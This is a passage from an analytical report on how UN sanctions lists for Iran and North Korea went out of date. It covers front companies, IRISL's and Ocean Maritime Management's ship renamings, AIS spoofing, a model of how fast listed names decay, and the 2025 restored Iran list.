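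The committee listed Behineh in April 2012, with a telephone number and a website. Behineh, Yas Air and SAD are the only companies that the committee, rather than the Council, added to the Iran list. The panel had investigated each company's arms trade before its listing, and the committee listed all three for breaches of the arms export ban, not for buying nuclear or missile equipment.

The difference in evidence may explain some of this. Iran could not lawfully export mortar shells to anyone, so the panel only had to show where the shells came from. Valves are used in refineries as well as reactors, so the panel had to find out who had ordered them. But evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because in Pentane's case the panel had a document from the listed buyer and the committee still did not act.

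### Eight cases without a proven violation

The 2013 report by the UN Panel of Experts covers nine cases involving equipment and materials rather than arms. The panel found a violation in only one, the case of the Arak valves. The other eight are below.

| Goods | Recipient or buyer | Suspected user | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control equipment | A person in Tehran | Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge company listed in 2006 | The person was a manager or director of Iranian Simatec Development Company, which several states said bought for Kalaye |
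| 200 steel bellows | A person in Tehran | Kalaye Electric | The address was that of Eyvaz Technic Company, which several states linked to Iran's enrichment sites |
| 14 rolls of cable | Daryabar, a freight forwarder in Tehran | Shahid Hemmat | A report that the cable was to go on to Shahid Hemmat |
| Lead acid batteries | Iranian Setnic Company | Uranium enrichment plants | A report that Setnic supplied the plants |
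| 28 boxes of carbon fibre | A "Science and Technology Park" in Iran | An unnamed Iranian entity | The panel linked it to the park, and two states linked it to nuclear procurement |
| Spare parts for small passenger planes | A Bahraini trader, for ANA Trading in Iran | The Iranian military | The panel associated ANA Trading with military procurement |
| 18 valves | Petroinstrument, a company in Sweden | Unknown | None |
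| Water measuring equipment | Behbood Farayand Control Co. | Unknown | None |

The control equipment case shows the limits of what the panel could establish for itself. It confirmed that the person who was to receive the parcel helped to run Simatec, but its only evidence connecting Simatec to Kalaye was what several governments told it. Their agreement is some evidence of the connection, but they may have shared the same intelligence, and the panel had no order or letter from Kalaye to support their account.

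The bellows are a weaker case because the matching address is decent evidence that the recipient was connected to Eyvaz, but much poorer evidence of what the bellows were for. Such parts have many industrial uses, and these were unsuitable for centrifuge rotors.

In the Swedish case, two Swedish banks reported suspicious transactions by the front company, Petroinstrument, in late 2010 and early 2011. Its founder, a naturalised Swedish citizen from Iran, had no training in the equipment the company was buying. After the customs paperwork had gone in, someone changed the consignee on the valves' air waybill from an address in a third country to one in Iran. A search of the founder's home then turned up several types of blank end-user certificates, the forms on which a buyer declares who will use the goods. This is strong evidence of deception, but the panel could not establish a violation because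 it could not identify the Iranian end user.

Only one of the nine cases was a proven violation, but the other eight were not necessarily innocent. A front company is meant to hide the real buyer, and the goods were so ordinary that the UN Panel of Experts needed to know the buyer to judge a case. An official of the Zangger Committee, a group of states that export nuclear equipment, had told the panel that 90 percent of Iran's procurement fell below the thresholds of the control lists. Some of the eight cases may well have been legitimate trade. For example, the panel found no link between the firm that ordered the water measuring equipment and any sensitive work.

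### Companies that took over the work

In December 2006 the Council listed Farayand Technique, which worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The UN Panel of Experts reported that by 2013 the Iran Centrifuge Technology Company (TESA) had taken over Farayand's activities. Several states stressed TESA's importance to the centrifuge programme, and it reportedly ran an assembly facility at the Natanz enrichment site. TESA belongs to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which the Council also listed in December 2006.

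This resembles the relationship between KOMID and Green Pine in North Korea, except that the 1718 Committee eventually listed Green Pine. TESA is not on the UN list. The asset freeze should still cover it as a subsidiary of a listed organisation, but a bank has to know who owns TESA before it can apply the freeze. The panel thought Iran could move its buying to unlisted companies with little disruption because it was unclear what "owned or controlled" meant.

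Some governments told the UN Panel of Experts that Iranian banks replaced one another in a similar way. They said that after the Council listed Bank Sepah in March 2007, its accounts moved to two other large banks, Bank Melli and Bank Mellat. They said a third, Post Bank of Iran, handled business for Sepah on behalf of the defence industries. Like Tanchon's substitutes, these were established banks with customers of their own. The panel did not publish any account records.

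### What the panel could not see

The panel learned of nearly every case because a government chose to report it, and many governments reported nothing. The latest resolution required UN member states to report on how they were applying the sanctions, but three-quarters had not done so by early 2011, and more than half still had not two years later. These reports covered general laws and procedures, so they were easier to write than an account of a seizure.

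The UN Panel of Experts wrote in 2012 that it knew of seizures that states had never reported to the committee. Some governments did not report because they wanted to protect their intelligence sources, and others because a court case was under way. The panel added in 2013 that the EU turns UN sanctions into its own law, so a customs or police officer might deal with a breach of EU rules without realising that the UN committee should also be told. Other states sent the goods back before they reported the case, so the panel could not inspect them.

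The panel was also unable to trace a payment from an Iranian buyer's financiers to a foreign supplier in any of its investigations up to 2013. The sums were too small to stand out in ordinary trade, and in several cases the shipping documents listed the goods at little or no value. This is a serious gap because a payment record is one of the few things that could have connected a front company to whoever it was acting for when nothing about the goods did.

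Reports of prohibited procurement then stopped. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) says that the panel had identified no cases during the past year and that states had reported none. Iran and six powers were close to the nuclear deal at the time. The panel suggested that Iran might have reduced its prohibited activities, and that states might have held back reports to avoid disrupting the talks.

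The arms trade gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. States had not formally reported any Iranian arms shipments that year, yet the panel judged from numerous press accounts that the shipments had continued. The panel had no comparable check on procurement, because journalists are much less likely to notice a parcel of valves than a shipment of weapons.

The panel stopped work after the deal and was still not functioning in September 2026, a year after the UN restored its sanctions on Iran.

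## How did listed shipping lines hide their fleets?

Iran and North Korea each had a state shipping line that investigators connected with arms shipments. A ship is much harder to hide than a parcel of valves because it has to enter ports, where officials inspect it, and it has a seven-digit IMO number, named after the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. The two lines changed nearly everything about their ships except this number, which stays with the hull when the name, flag or owner changes.

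### IRISL renames its ships

In September 2008 the United States listed Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) and its 123 ships for the company's role in supplying Iran's weapons programmes. According to Iran Watch, OFAC published the ships' IMO numbers along with their names, but it told US banks to reject any transfer that mentioned a listed ship's name. IRISL soon began renaming the ships.

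The UN Panel of Experts reported in 2011, using information from states, that 76 of 123 IRISL ships had changed their names between late 2008 and mid-2010. Iran Watch had put the number at 80 or more by March 2010, but its table of renamed ships has only 76 rows. That matches the panel's figure, so the two counts may not be independent. Both are probably too low for the whole period, since the panel noted further renaming afterwards.

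IRISL renamed *Iran Brave* as *Margrave* and *Iran Dolphin* as *Alameda*. It dropped "Iran" from the names of all forty of the renamed ships that had it, and repainted some of the ships. OFAC's director had promised to update the US list within two weeks of learning of a new name, but by March 2010 the list included none of the new names.

The Security Council first listed parts of IRISL on 9 June 2010, when resolution 1929 named three affiliates: Irano Hind Shipping Company, IRISL Benelux and South Shipping Line Iran. The renaming that the panel counted followed the US listing, and IRISL had done most or all of it before the UN listing.

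IRISL's ships had started to leave the Iranian flag even earlier. Iranian-flagged tonnage fell by nearly 43 percent during 2007, according to the UN Panel of Experts, and by January 2010 almost 94 percent of Iranian-controlled tonnage was on foreign registers, mainly Malta's. The panel saw this as a response to sanctions, which may be right, since the Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. But shipowners everywhere use foreign flags to save money, and one state suggested to the panel that Malta's flag was chosen because its good safety record means its ships attract fewer random checks.

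### New companies for an old fleet

Renaming a ship hides it only from someone searching for its old name. IRISL was still the registered owner of sixteen of the renamed ships in the Iran Watch table. It had also transferred most of the others, on paper, to shell companies, mainly in Malta, Germany and Hong Kong.

The shell companies were poorly hidden. Fourteen of them, each owning one ship, shared the office of IRISL's local company in an apartment building in Sliema, Malta. The ship *Seventh Ocean* became the *Gabion*, and its new owner was a company called Seventh Ocean at the Hamburg address of IRISL's European branch. A Tehran firm, Soroush Sarzamin Asatir, took over managing dozens of the ships and seemed to have no other customers. Anyone who looked up the addresses could have seen the connection, but a bank clerk who checked a name against the US list would have found nothing.

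IRISL also transferred its container services to Hafiz Darya Shipping Lines in 2009, and Sapid Shipping took over its bulk and general cargo business. IRISL was the world's 23rd-largest container line in 2007. By April 2011 it had dropped out of the top 100, and Hafiz Darya ranked 22nd, with room for about 89,500 standard containers.

The UN Panel of Experts concluded that IRISL was still operating the ships it had given away on paper. The rankings support this, since a new line could hardly have built a business that size in two years. The panel had weaker evidence about the people behind the shell companies. It cited newspaper investigations that connected them to senior IRISL managers but published no company records of its own.

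The panel recommended that the Council ask states for more information about Hafiz Darya and Sapid "with a view toward eventual designation", but the Council never listed either company. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) gives all 121 names on which sanctions came back into force that September. They include the three IRISL affiliates the Council listed in 2010, but not Hafiz Darya, Sapid or IRISL itself.

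### Paragraph 20

The Council had expected IRISL to transfer its business. Paragraph 20 of resolution 1929 asked states to tell the 1737 Committee whenever IRISL moved ships or activities to other companies in a possible attempt to evade sanctions, including by renaming or re-registering ships. The request also covered Iran Air's cargo division. The European Union went further and required its members to report such transfers.

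The request made sense, because a flag registry has to process a change of name and so learns of it before almost anyone else. But it came after IRISL had renamed most of its fleet, and it did not require the committee to add the new names to a list. In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts wrote that nobody published a single, regularly updated record of IRISL's ships and companies. Some governments kept their own lists, and some relied on IMO numbers, which the panel recommended that all states use.

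In 2013 the Council made a similar request about North Korean ships in paragraph 19 of resolution 2094. The request was tested on a large scale in 2014.

### Ocean Maritime Management

Ocean Maritime Management Company (OMM) was the largest shipping enterprise under North Korea's Ministry of Land and Marine Transport. In July 2013 Panama stopped one of its ships, the *Chong Chon Gang*, which was carrying hidden arms from Cuba to North Korea. The 1718 Committee listed OMM on 28 July 2014 for its part in arranging the shipment.

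OMM controlled 14 active ships on that day. The UN Panel of Experts reported in February 2015 that 13 of them had since changed their names, owners and managers. Each new owner had a single ship and was named after it. Cholryong Shipping, for example, owned the *Chol Ryong*. Officials at the North Korean embassy in London submitted the changes to the IMO, which has its headquarters there. The ships kept sailing after OMM disappeared from the IMO's database.

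Some of the new companies were formed before the listing. Three of the 13 new owners and all three new management companies were formed between 30 April and 2 July 2014. The company that became the owner of the *Chong Chon Gang* was formed on 12 June, more than six weeks before the listing. OMM had good reason to prepare, because the arms shipment had taken place a year earlier, and both the panel and several states had recommended the listing.

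According to the UN Panel of Experts, OMM and three other companies had been exchanging the roles of owner, manager and operator at various times since 1999. Several ships changed their registrations at the same time in October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test. Some of these changes came before any UN sanctions, so they can't all have been responses to sanctions.

Twelve of the 14 ships reportedly visited foreign ports or sailed near them after the listing, and port inspectors examined six. But the panel knew of no state that had frozen any of the ships, and no state had reported a transfer under paragraph 19.

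The panel asked the committee to add 34 companies, including both previous and new owners, to its list as "OMM entities". It supplied each company's IMO number, which the International Maritime Organization assigns to shipping companies as well as ships. Listing the companies would have helped banks recognise the existing shells, but not any set up later.

### The ship that kept its name

The fourteenth ship, the *Mu Du Bong*, ran onto a reef off Mexico two weeks before the listing, and Mexico detained it over the environmental damage. Its registered owner since 2008 had been Mudubong Shipping, so the panel had to show that OMM actually controlled it.

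The evidence linking OMM to the ship was unusually good. A May 2014 contract named OMM as the ship's manager and operator. Foreign port inspectors had recorded OMM as its owner or operator for years, and OMM and Mudubong had the same contact details. On 5 August, eight days after the listing, a North Korean in Bangkok called Ri Phyong Gu signed a salvage agreement as Mudubong's legal representative. Ri, who also used the name Steven Lee, had held the title of OMM's Bangkok director, or a similar one, since at least 2005.

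Ri told the UN Panel of Experts that he was not OMM's representative. His employer, the Thai firm Mariner's Shipping, said that Mudubong had asked it for help and OMM had not. That may be literally true. A single-ship company is useful because a business partner can truthfully say that it dealt with that company rather than with OMM. The panel needed a contract, inspection records and emails to connect this one ship to OMM. The *Mu Du Bong* was still in detention when the panel reported again in early 2016.

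### OMM gains ships while under a freeze

The UN Panel of Experts found in 2016 that OMM had acquired ships five months after its listing by taking other ships hostage, even though an asset freeze should at least stop a company from acquiring more assets.

OMM worked through Mirae Shipping, which had offices in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and chartered ships from foreign owners. After Mirae fell behind on its payments, the owners and their lenders asked maritime courts in Wuhan and Qingdao in August and September 2014 to detain several of the ships. North Korea's harbour authority then detained ships belonging to the same claimants, on the pretext of tax evasion.

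A ministry official who had worked for OMM in Singapore negotiated an exchange, which the two sides settled in December. The claimants released Mirae's ships, cancelled its debts, and gave up one more ship without payment. The panel concluded that OMM and the ministry had used coercion to obtain at least two of the ships Mirae had operated, the *Great Hope* and the *Benevolence 2*. The panel had no reason to think the claimants had helped OMM willingly.

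The panel also found a fifteenth North Korean ship in OMM's fleet, the *Hoe Ryong*, and reported that nine of the 15 still seemed to be in service. It listed another 13 ships, under foreign flags, that it linked to OMM with varying confidence. The crews on such ships resembled those of OMM's own fleet. They included a political secretary, and portraits of North Korea's leaders hung on the cabin walls.

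Russia and Japan gave different reasons for not freezing ships. Russia wrote to the panel in January 2016 that it had no evidence connecting some of the ships to OMM, and that it would apply the sanctions once the committee had listed the companies that owned them. The panel replied that the freeze already covered anyone acting for OMM. The *Hui Chon* sheltered from bad weather in Japanese waters for four days in March 2015, but it never entered a port, and Japan held that the law of the sea gave it no grounds to detain the ship. Listing the companies that owned the ships would have met Russia's objection, but it would not have changed Japan's legal position.

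### Listing the hull

On 2 March 2016 the Council adopted resolution 2270, which listed 31 ships and their IMO numbers in an annex. The resolution declared the ships to be resources that OMM controlled or operated, and therefore subject to the asset freeze. A port authority could now identify a listed ship by its IMO number, without having to work out who was behind Cholryong Shipping.

The 1718 Committee published a fuller version in June 2017, on the panel's recommendation. The UN Security Council's *List of designated vessels contained in the Panel's Recommendation #3* (2017) has 22 ships, with past and present names. The entry for the ship with IMO number 8606173 shows how much can change around a hull. (The MMSI is a nine-digit number that identifies a ship's radio equipment.)

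| Identifier | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ryong Gun Bong | Chol Ryong | Pukchong 33 |
| Call sign | HMYJ | HMBR | HMZA5 |
| MMSI | 445268000 | 445144000 | 445548000 |
| IMO number | 8606173 | 8606173 | 8606173 |

Listing the ships by IMO number didn't stop the renaming. Nine of the 22 ships have a newer name in the June 2017 list than in the panel's report of early 2016. The panel had thought two of the nine, the *Ji Hye San* and the *Se Pho*, might be on their way to the scrapyard. But an official who searched for the *Pukchong 33*'s IMO number would have found the ship on the list even if it had still been listed as the *Chol Ryong*.

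A list of ships can also be out of date because it includes ships that have been scrapped. The entry for the *South Hill 2* notes that the ship was reportedly broken up on 17 January 2016, more than six weeks before the Council listed it. This error is fairly harmless, since there was no ship left to freeze.

### Why nine ships came off the list

A hull number identifies a ship with certainty but doesn't show who controls it. The committee removed four of the 31 ships on 21 March 2016, less than three weeks after the Council listed them. One of the four, the *Jin Teng*, was already being held in the Philippines, according to Marine Link's *UN North Korea Sanctions on 4 Black-listed Ships Lifted* (2016).

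China had asked for the four ships to be removed from the sanctions list. Nichols and Charbonneau (2016), in *U.N. North Korea Sanctions Lifted On Four Ships, U.S. Official Says*, quote China's ambassador as saying that the ships did not belong to OMM and that the listing was a mistake. A US official told them instead that the ships were removed because China had obtained written commitments that they would stop using North Korean crews. The committee's own notice, the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1718 (2006) Removes Names of* (2016), combines the two explanations, stating that OMM did not control the ships and referring to "new measures" that had established confidence in this.

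The two reasons don't fit together well. If the ships had never been connected to OMM, the committee would not have needed a promise about their crews. Most likely, the case against the ships rested largely on their crews, and members disagreed about how much a North Korean crew proved. The promise let members settle the matter without resolving that disagreement.

The committee removed five more ships in December 2016, after similar assurances from China, according to gCaptain's *Ships off UN blacklist after China promises to halt use of North*. Splash247's *Sanctions lifted on five North Korean freighters* names them. Five of the nine ships removed that year appear in the table of foreign-flagged ships in the UN Panel of Experts' 2016 report.

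| Ship | Removal | What the panel had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Karo | March 2016 | A state said that OMM controlled it in June 2015, and two of its crew had come from OMM ships |
| Gold Star 3 | December 2016 | Formerly the *Benevolence 2*, from the exchange of December 2014; since sold |
| Orion Star | December 2016 | A state said that OMM controlled it |
| Ever Bright 88 | December 2016 | A state said that OMM controlled it, and the panel was still investigating |
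| South Hill 5 | December 2016 | In service under the flag of Palau |
| The other four | March and December 2016 | Not in the table |

The panel had little evidence in several of these cases, so some of the removals may have been right. The removal of the *Gold Star 3* is the most doubtful, because the panel had concluded that OMM obtained the ship by coercion while under sanctions, although a later sale could have ended OMM's control.

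### Can a ship fake its number?

In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts wrote that it knew of no cases of fabricated IMO numbers, which did not rule out unreported ones. Iranian shippers had already altered other identifying marks. They had painted the prefix SOLE over the original BFKU on the containers of ammunition that Nigeria found in Lagos, making the containers harder to trace in commercial databases.

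Iran Watch pointed out in 2010 that cargo documents such as letters of credit often leave out a ship's IMO number. A bank that finances a shipment might therefore have only the ship's name to check, even when the sanctions list includes the number.

Ships also broadcast their name, number and position by radio, through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The signal depends on data someone enters, so it can be wrong. The UN Panel of Experts noted in 2016 that the signal from one OMM ship, the *Ryong Rim*, contained data from unrelated ships. The Panel could not say for certain whether the ship was still in service, and it did not say whether the false data was deliberate.

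Ships can also stop transmitting their position. The UN Panel of Experts commissioned a study of the movements of 100 ships between 2008 and 2014. It found repeated gaps in their Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals, some spanning 2,500 nautical miles. Technical faults often interrupt AIS, but the study concluded that gaps this long raised serious concerns that crews had switched it off on purpose.

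The UN panel's 2019 report on North Korea described how the tanker *Yuk Tung*, which the committee had listed the year before, transmitted the IMO number of an unrelated ship while it took on fuel from another vessel at sea. The number was genuine, so checking that it existed would not have exposed the fraud. An inspector on board can compare the broadcast number with the one on the hull and in the ship's papers, but a bank or fuel trader dealing with a ship at sea usually has to rely on the signal and whatever documents the other side provides.

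## How quickly does a listing go out of date?

A listing works as intended until the company changes its name or another firm takes over its work. The entry is then wrong or incomplete until someone notices the change and the keeper of the list corrects it. How long a list stays useful therefore depends on how soon such a change happens, how long it goes unnoticed, and how long the correction takes.

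### The dated cases

The table gives these delays for five cases. If the records show only that a change had happened by a certain date, the figure is a maximum.

| Case | Listing to change | Change to detection | Detection to correction | Listing to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Pine takes over from KOMID | At most 13 months, including detection | Included at left | 24 months | 3 years |
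| Shahid Hemmat orders goods as Tiz Pars | At most 4 months | Unknown | Unknown | 3 years 5 months |
| Pars Air becomes Yas Air | 9 to 21 months, counted from its parent's listing | 2 to 3 years | 21 months | 5 years 9 months |
| IRISL renames 76 of 123 ships | Up to 21 months, counted from the US listing | At most 18 months | Unknown | The UN never listed the ships |
| OMM renames 13 of 14 ships | At most 210 days, including detection | Included at left | 12 months | 19 months |

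According to Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which keeps the country's sanctions list, the airline registered in 2000 as Qeshm Air and became Yas Air in 2008 (*Modification of 12.12.2025 with entry into force on 12.12.2025*, 2025). SECO's history omits Pars Air, which the UN gives as the previous name, so the 2008 date is a little uncertain. If it is right, the airline had used its new name for two to three years when Turkey found weapons on one of its planes.

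The detection dates are mostly the dates of public reports. Governments probably knew of some changes earlier. If so, detection was faster and correction slower than the table shows. The 1718 Committee, for example, listed Tanchon's substitute Amroggang about two and a half years after the United States publicly identified it.

For both Green Pine and the OMM fleet, roughly two-thirds of the delay came after the panel published its findings, so better detection could have shortened only the remaining third.

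Correction times also varied widely. The UN Security Council committee added Taeryonggang and Saeng Pil on the same day in June 2017. The panel had requested Taeryonggang's addition four months earlier and had first reported the name Saeng Pil six years earlier.

Averages of such figures would be too low because they leave out cases that were never corrected. The U.S. Treasury listed Hafiz Darya, IRISL's successor in container shipping, in June 2010. More than fourteen years after the UN Panel of Experts (2011) raised the company with the Council, it was still not on the UN list. A fair average would have to count this delay as fourteen years so far, and the same goes for Pouya Air, the later name of Yas Air.

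### A rate for renaming

The two fleets are the only cases where we know both how many ships kept their names and how many didn't, which is enough to estimate a rough rate of renaming.

Suppose that owners abandon listed names at a constant rate $r$, so that the same fraction of the remaining names disappears in every short period. The share of names still correct after $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = e^{-rt}$$

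and half the names are out of date after $0.693/r$ years, the half-life.

For IRISL, 47 of 123 ships (38 percent) still had their old names after about 1.6 years. If ships are renamed at a constant rate $r$, then $e^{-1.6r} = 0.38$, which gives $r \approx 0.6$ a year and a half-life of about 14 months. For OMM, one of 14 ships (7 percent) still had its old name after 210 days (0.575 years), which gives $r \approx 4.6$ a year and a half-life of about 55 days.

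Now suppose that someone corrects the whole list every $T$ years. Just after an update every name is right, and just before the next one only $e^{-rT}$ of them are. The average share correct over the whole period is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

| | IRISL's rate | OMM's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a name | 14 months | 55 days |
| Average share correct with yearly updates | 75 percent | 22 percent |
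| Average share correct with updates every five years | 32 percent | 4 percent |
| Time between updates that keeps the average at 90 percent | 4 months | 17 days |

This is still too generous, because it assumes each update catches every change made so far. If the list always runs $L$ years behind events, a name on it is correct only if the ship has not changed its name in the past $L$ years. The share correct is then $e^{-rL}$, however often the list is reissued. At IRISL's rate, 30 percent of the names are correct with a lag of two years (the time it took to list Green Pine after the panel reported on it), and just over 80 percent with a lag of four months.

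The calculation also assumes that a ship may change its name more than once, and some of IRISL's ships did. The U.S. Treasury listed one container ship as the *Armis*, with *Iran Zanjan* and *Visea* as former names. On 24 March 2011, OFAC updated its existing entries for ten IRISL ships with new names or other details.

### How far to trust the rate

IRISL's half-life does not change much under different assumptions. It rises to about 15 months if counted from the US listing in September 2008 instead of late 2008. It falls to about 12 months using Iran Watch's higher count of at least 80 renamed ships by March 2010.

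OMM's half-life of 55 days depends on a single ship, the *Mu Du Bong*, which kept its name and was in detention in Mexico. If one more ship had kept its name, the half-life would be 75 days. If the *Mu Du Bong* had changed its name too, the formula would give an infinite rate. The data support a half-life of a few months at most, but not a figure as precise as 55 days.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the model. OMM's managers had begun forming new companies before the listing, and they changed the ships' names, owners and managers together. Renaming was much slower afterwards. Nine of the 22 ships on the committee's June 2017 list had changed their names in the roughly 16 months since the panel's report of early 2016. That gives $r \approx 0.4$, less than a tenth of OMM's first rate, and a half-life of about 21 months.

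OMM's figure for five-yearly updates is therefore far too pessimistic, because the early pace of renaming didn't last. But a fixed timetable is a poor way to maintain a list when so many changes come soon after listing. By July 2015, when an annual review would have taken place, almost all the listed names of OMM's ships had been wrong for at least five months. Checking two or three months after a new listing, and less often after that, would probably catch more changes for the same effort.

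How often ships change names is also a poor guide to how often companies do. Renaming a ship takes some paperwork and repainting, while a manufacturer has customers, licences and bank accounts under its old name. The panels' case reports can't supply a rate for companies, because they seldom mention firms that didn't change.

The eight North Korean entities listed by July 2009 allow a very crude estimate. By May 2010 the panel had reported substitutes for at least two of them, KOMID and Tanchon. Two in eight over about a year would mean $r \approx 0.3$ and a half-life of more than two years. The true half-life could be shorter, since the panel may have missed other substitutes. It could also be longer, because KOMID and Tanchon kept using their own names. Their entries stayed accurate but covered less and less of the business the Council had meant to stop.

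Listed names can stay in use for years. Green Pine's sister company, Natural Resources, exhibited at trade fairs under that name three years after the committee listed it. Counting every new name as the loss of an old one therefore overstates how much of a list is out of date.

### The Iran list as a test

When the UN restored its sanctions on Iran on 27 September 2025, it brought back a list that nobody had corrected for almost eleven years. In the copy that the UN Security Council website generated the next day, 53 of the 121 entries show an amendment, and every amendment is dated 17 December 2014.

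The committee amended 42 of the 43 entries for individuals but only 11 of the 78 for companies and other bodies. At least some of these amendments added recent information. The entry for Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, who worked on uranium conversion, includes a diplomatic passport issued in June 2014, six months before the amendment.

For companies, most entries still have the wording of the day they joined the list.

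| Date of listing | Companies and other bodies | Entries with no amendment | Age of those entries when restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2006 | 10 | 9 | 18.8 years |
| 24 March 2007 | 13 | 12 | 18.5 years |
| 3 March 2008 | 12 | 11 | 17.6 years |
| 9 June 2010 | 40 | 33 | 15.3 years |
| April and December 2012 | 3 | 2 | 13.4 and 12.8 years |

The 67 unamended entries were almost 17 years old on average. Some of that age built up after the committee's work ended with the nuclear deal of 2015, and the snapback restored the old names. But nine of the ten companies listed in December 2006 had already gone eight years without a correction when the committee made its last changes.

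Some details on the list are now out of date. It describes Qasem Soleimani as commander of the Qods Force and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has asked to interview the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. A US drone strike killed Soleimani in January 2020, and assassins killed Fakhrizadeh that November. Other details were out of date from the start. The only passport given for Ali Hajinia Leilabadi, the head of a company that supplied the Arak reactor, expired in October 2005, fourteen months before the Council listed him.

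It is harder to say how many of the company names are out of date. At IRISL's rate, fewer than one in 500 would have survived from December 2014 to September 2025. That is plainly wrong, because the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, Bank Sepah and Malek Ashtar University all still use the names that the Council listed. Such institutions have little reason to change, or can't easily do so. If a fraction $p$ of the names is permanent in this way, the share correct falls towards $p$ rather than towards zero:

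$$S(t) = p + (1-p)\,e^{-rt}$$

Most of the entries that go out of date are then those for trading companies and fronts. These are the names a supplier abroad is most likely to see on an order, so a mostly correct list can still fail when the supplier checks a buyer's name, which is when the list is most needed.

Only one of the 78 entries lists a former name and only 15 list an alias, so the entries give almost no evidence of change. An empty field may mean that the company never used another name or that nobody recorded it. Other governments' lists help distinguish the two cases.

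### What the British, European and Swiss lists added

The European Union acted fastest, two days after the restoration, and mostly copied the old text. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1982* (2025) includes all 43 people and 78 companies and other bodies. Its entry for Yas Air gives Pars Air as the old name and does not mention Pouya Air.

Copying the list also introduced omissions and errors. The UN list gives a passport number for 16 of the people, and the EU's version leaves out six of those numbers. The Council of the European Union also dates the UN listing of Yas Air to 10 December 2012 instead of 20 December, and the listing of the Cruise Missile Industry Group to 2008 instead of 2007. The wrong dates are harmless to a bank, but a missing passport number can make it harder to tell apart two people with similar names.

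The United Kingdom followed on 1 October. It had imposed its own sanctions on 78 of the 121 names (20 people and 58 companies) in October 2023, and the main change to those entries in 2025 was a note that UN sanctions now applied as well. It also added the other 43 names. The *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025) from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, sets out both groups.

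The UK published entries on the same day for 58 companies it had already listed and 20 it added in 2025, which makes the two groups useful to compare. In the British notice, 48 of the 58 have at least one alias, but only 12 have any alias or former name in the name fields of the UN list. Only five of the 20 newer companies have an alias, and the British entries give no names for them that the UN list lacks.

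Many of the extra aliases are spellings, abbreviations or translations rather than changes that the UN missed, and "Sabalan" for Sabalan Company adds very little. Others are much more useful. For Farayand Technique, the centrifuge company, OFSI gives the alias "Technology of Centrifuge of Iran Company". This looks like another translation of Iran Centrifuge Technology Company (TESA), which took over Farayand's work and has never been on the UN list. If so, the British entry lists the successor as another name for Farayand.

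The Swiss list is the most detailed of the three. The UN entry for Electro Sanam, a front for Iran's missile industry, has two sets of initials as aliases and no address. The Swiss entry has seven aliases, two addresses, telephone numbers, a company registration number and a national identification number. The Swiss list also gives an earlier name, Rahsaz Institute, for Rahab Engineering Institute, whose UN entry has no other names. It includes Sabalan and SAPICO among the aliases of the missile maker Shahid Hemmat, a link missing from that company's UN entry.

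Yas Air shows how far the lists had drifted apart.

| List | Date of the version | Other names for Yas Air |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 28 September 2025 | Pars Air, in the free text only |
| European Union | 29 September 2025 | Pars Air, in the free text only |
| United Kingdom | 1 October 2025 | Pars Air, Pouya Air, Pouya Airlines, Qeshm Air, Yas Air Kish, YasAir Cargo Airline |
| Switzerland | 12 December 2025 | The same six, and Pars Aviation Service Company |

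The British entry dates from October 2023, so the name Pouya Air was probably on a public sanctions list almost two years before the UN restored an entry that did not include it.

Governments also did not reliably adopt each other's corrections. Switzerland added some of the restored names on 21 October 2025 and eight more, including Farayand Technique, on 12 December, eleven weeks after the snapback. The Swiss entry repeats the UN's single line about the company and gives no aliases, although the British list had included four for the previous two years.

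All three governments also listed Soleimani and Fakhrizadeh, without mentioning in their notices that both men are dead. Freezing a dead man's assets may still be useful, since he may have left money behind.

In at least one case the restoration seems to have replaced newer information with older information. The UN list describes Ahmad Derakhshandeh as chairman and managing director of Bank Sepah, the post he held when the Council listed him in 2007. OFSI calls him the former chairman. Switzerland had listed him in 2023 as chief executive of a different bank, Shahr Bank. When SECO brought the Swiss entry into line with the UN's in December 2025, it appears to have replaced the Shahr Bank job with his old post at Bank Sepah.

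## Why are the lists not kept up to date?

In May 2010 the North Korea list named only eight entities and five people. The UN Panel of Experts wrote that these few names "seriously understate the number of known entities and individuals" engaged in banned work. It added that the committee had not yet dealt with anyone standing in for the listed companies, and that those companies might use aliases to avoid the sanctions. All seven experts signed the report, including those from Russia and China.

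### How a correction is made

A correction goes through much the same procedure as a new listing, so it is approved if no member objects. Under the UN Security Council guidelines for the Iran committee, a late objection has no effect. If a member objects in time, the committee may meet to discuss the proposal but can still adopt it only by consensus.

The Iran committee's guidelines, written three years before the committee had a panel, provide only for proposals from member states. They describe what a proposal should include but set no standard of proof. They also don't require members to explain their objections, so in practice the evidence has to satisfy the most sceptical of the fifteen members.

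A member can also place a hold on a correction. If members still can't agree, some committees can take the matter further. Under the United Nations (2023) guidelines for the Haiti sanctions committee, for example, the chair may refer it to the Security Council. That could overcome an elected member's objection, but a permanent member could veto the proposal there as well.

The correction of the entry for North Korea's defence ministry was thorough but took about three years, although nobody had concealed the change of name. The Security Council listed the ministry in December 2017 as the Ministry of the People's Armed Forces. North Korea was using the name "Ministry of National Defence" by early 2021. The United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2024) shows that on 7 March 2024 the committee made this the main name, moved the old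 name to the field for former names, and added three variants as aliases.

The committee also amended 16 entries on 29 June 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends 16 Entries on Its Sanctions List* (2023). One now describes Ri Je-son as the former minister of atomic energy industry. Such changes bring nobody new under the sanctions, so members have less reason to fight over them.

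### When new names were added

The table counts the companies and other bodies, excluding ships, on each list by the year they were listed. It also shows whether the Council named them in a resolution or its committee added them.

| Year | North Korea list | Iran list |
|---|---|---|
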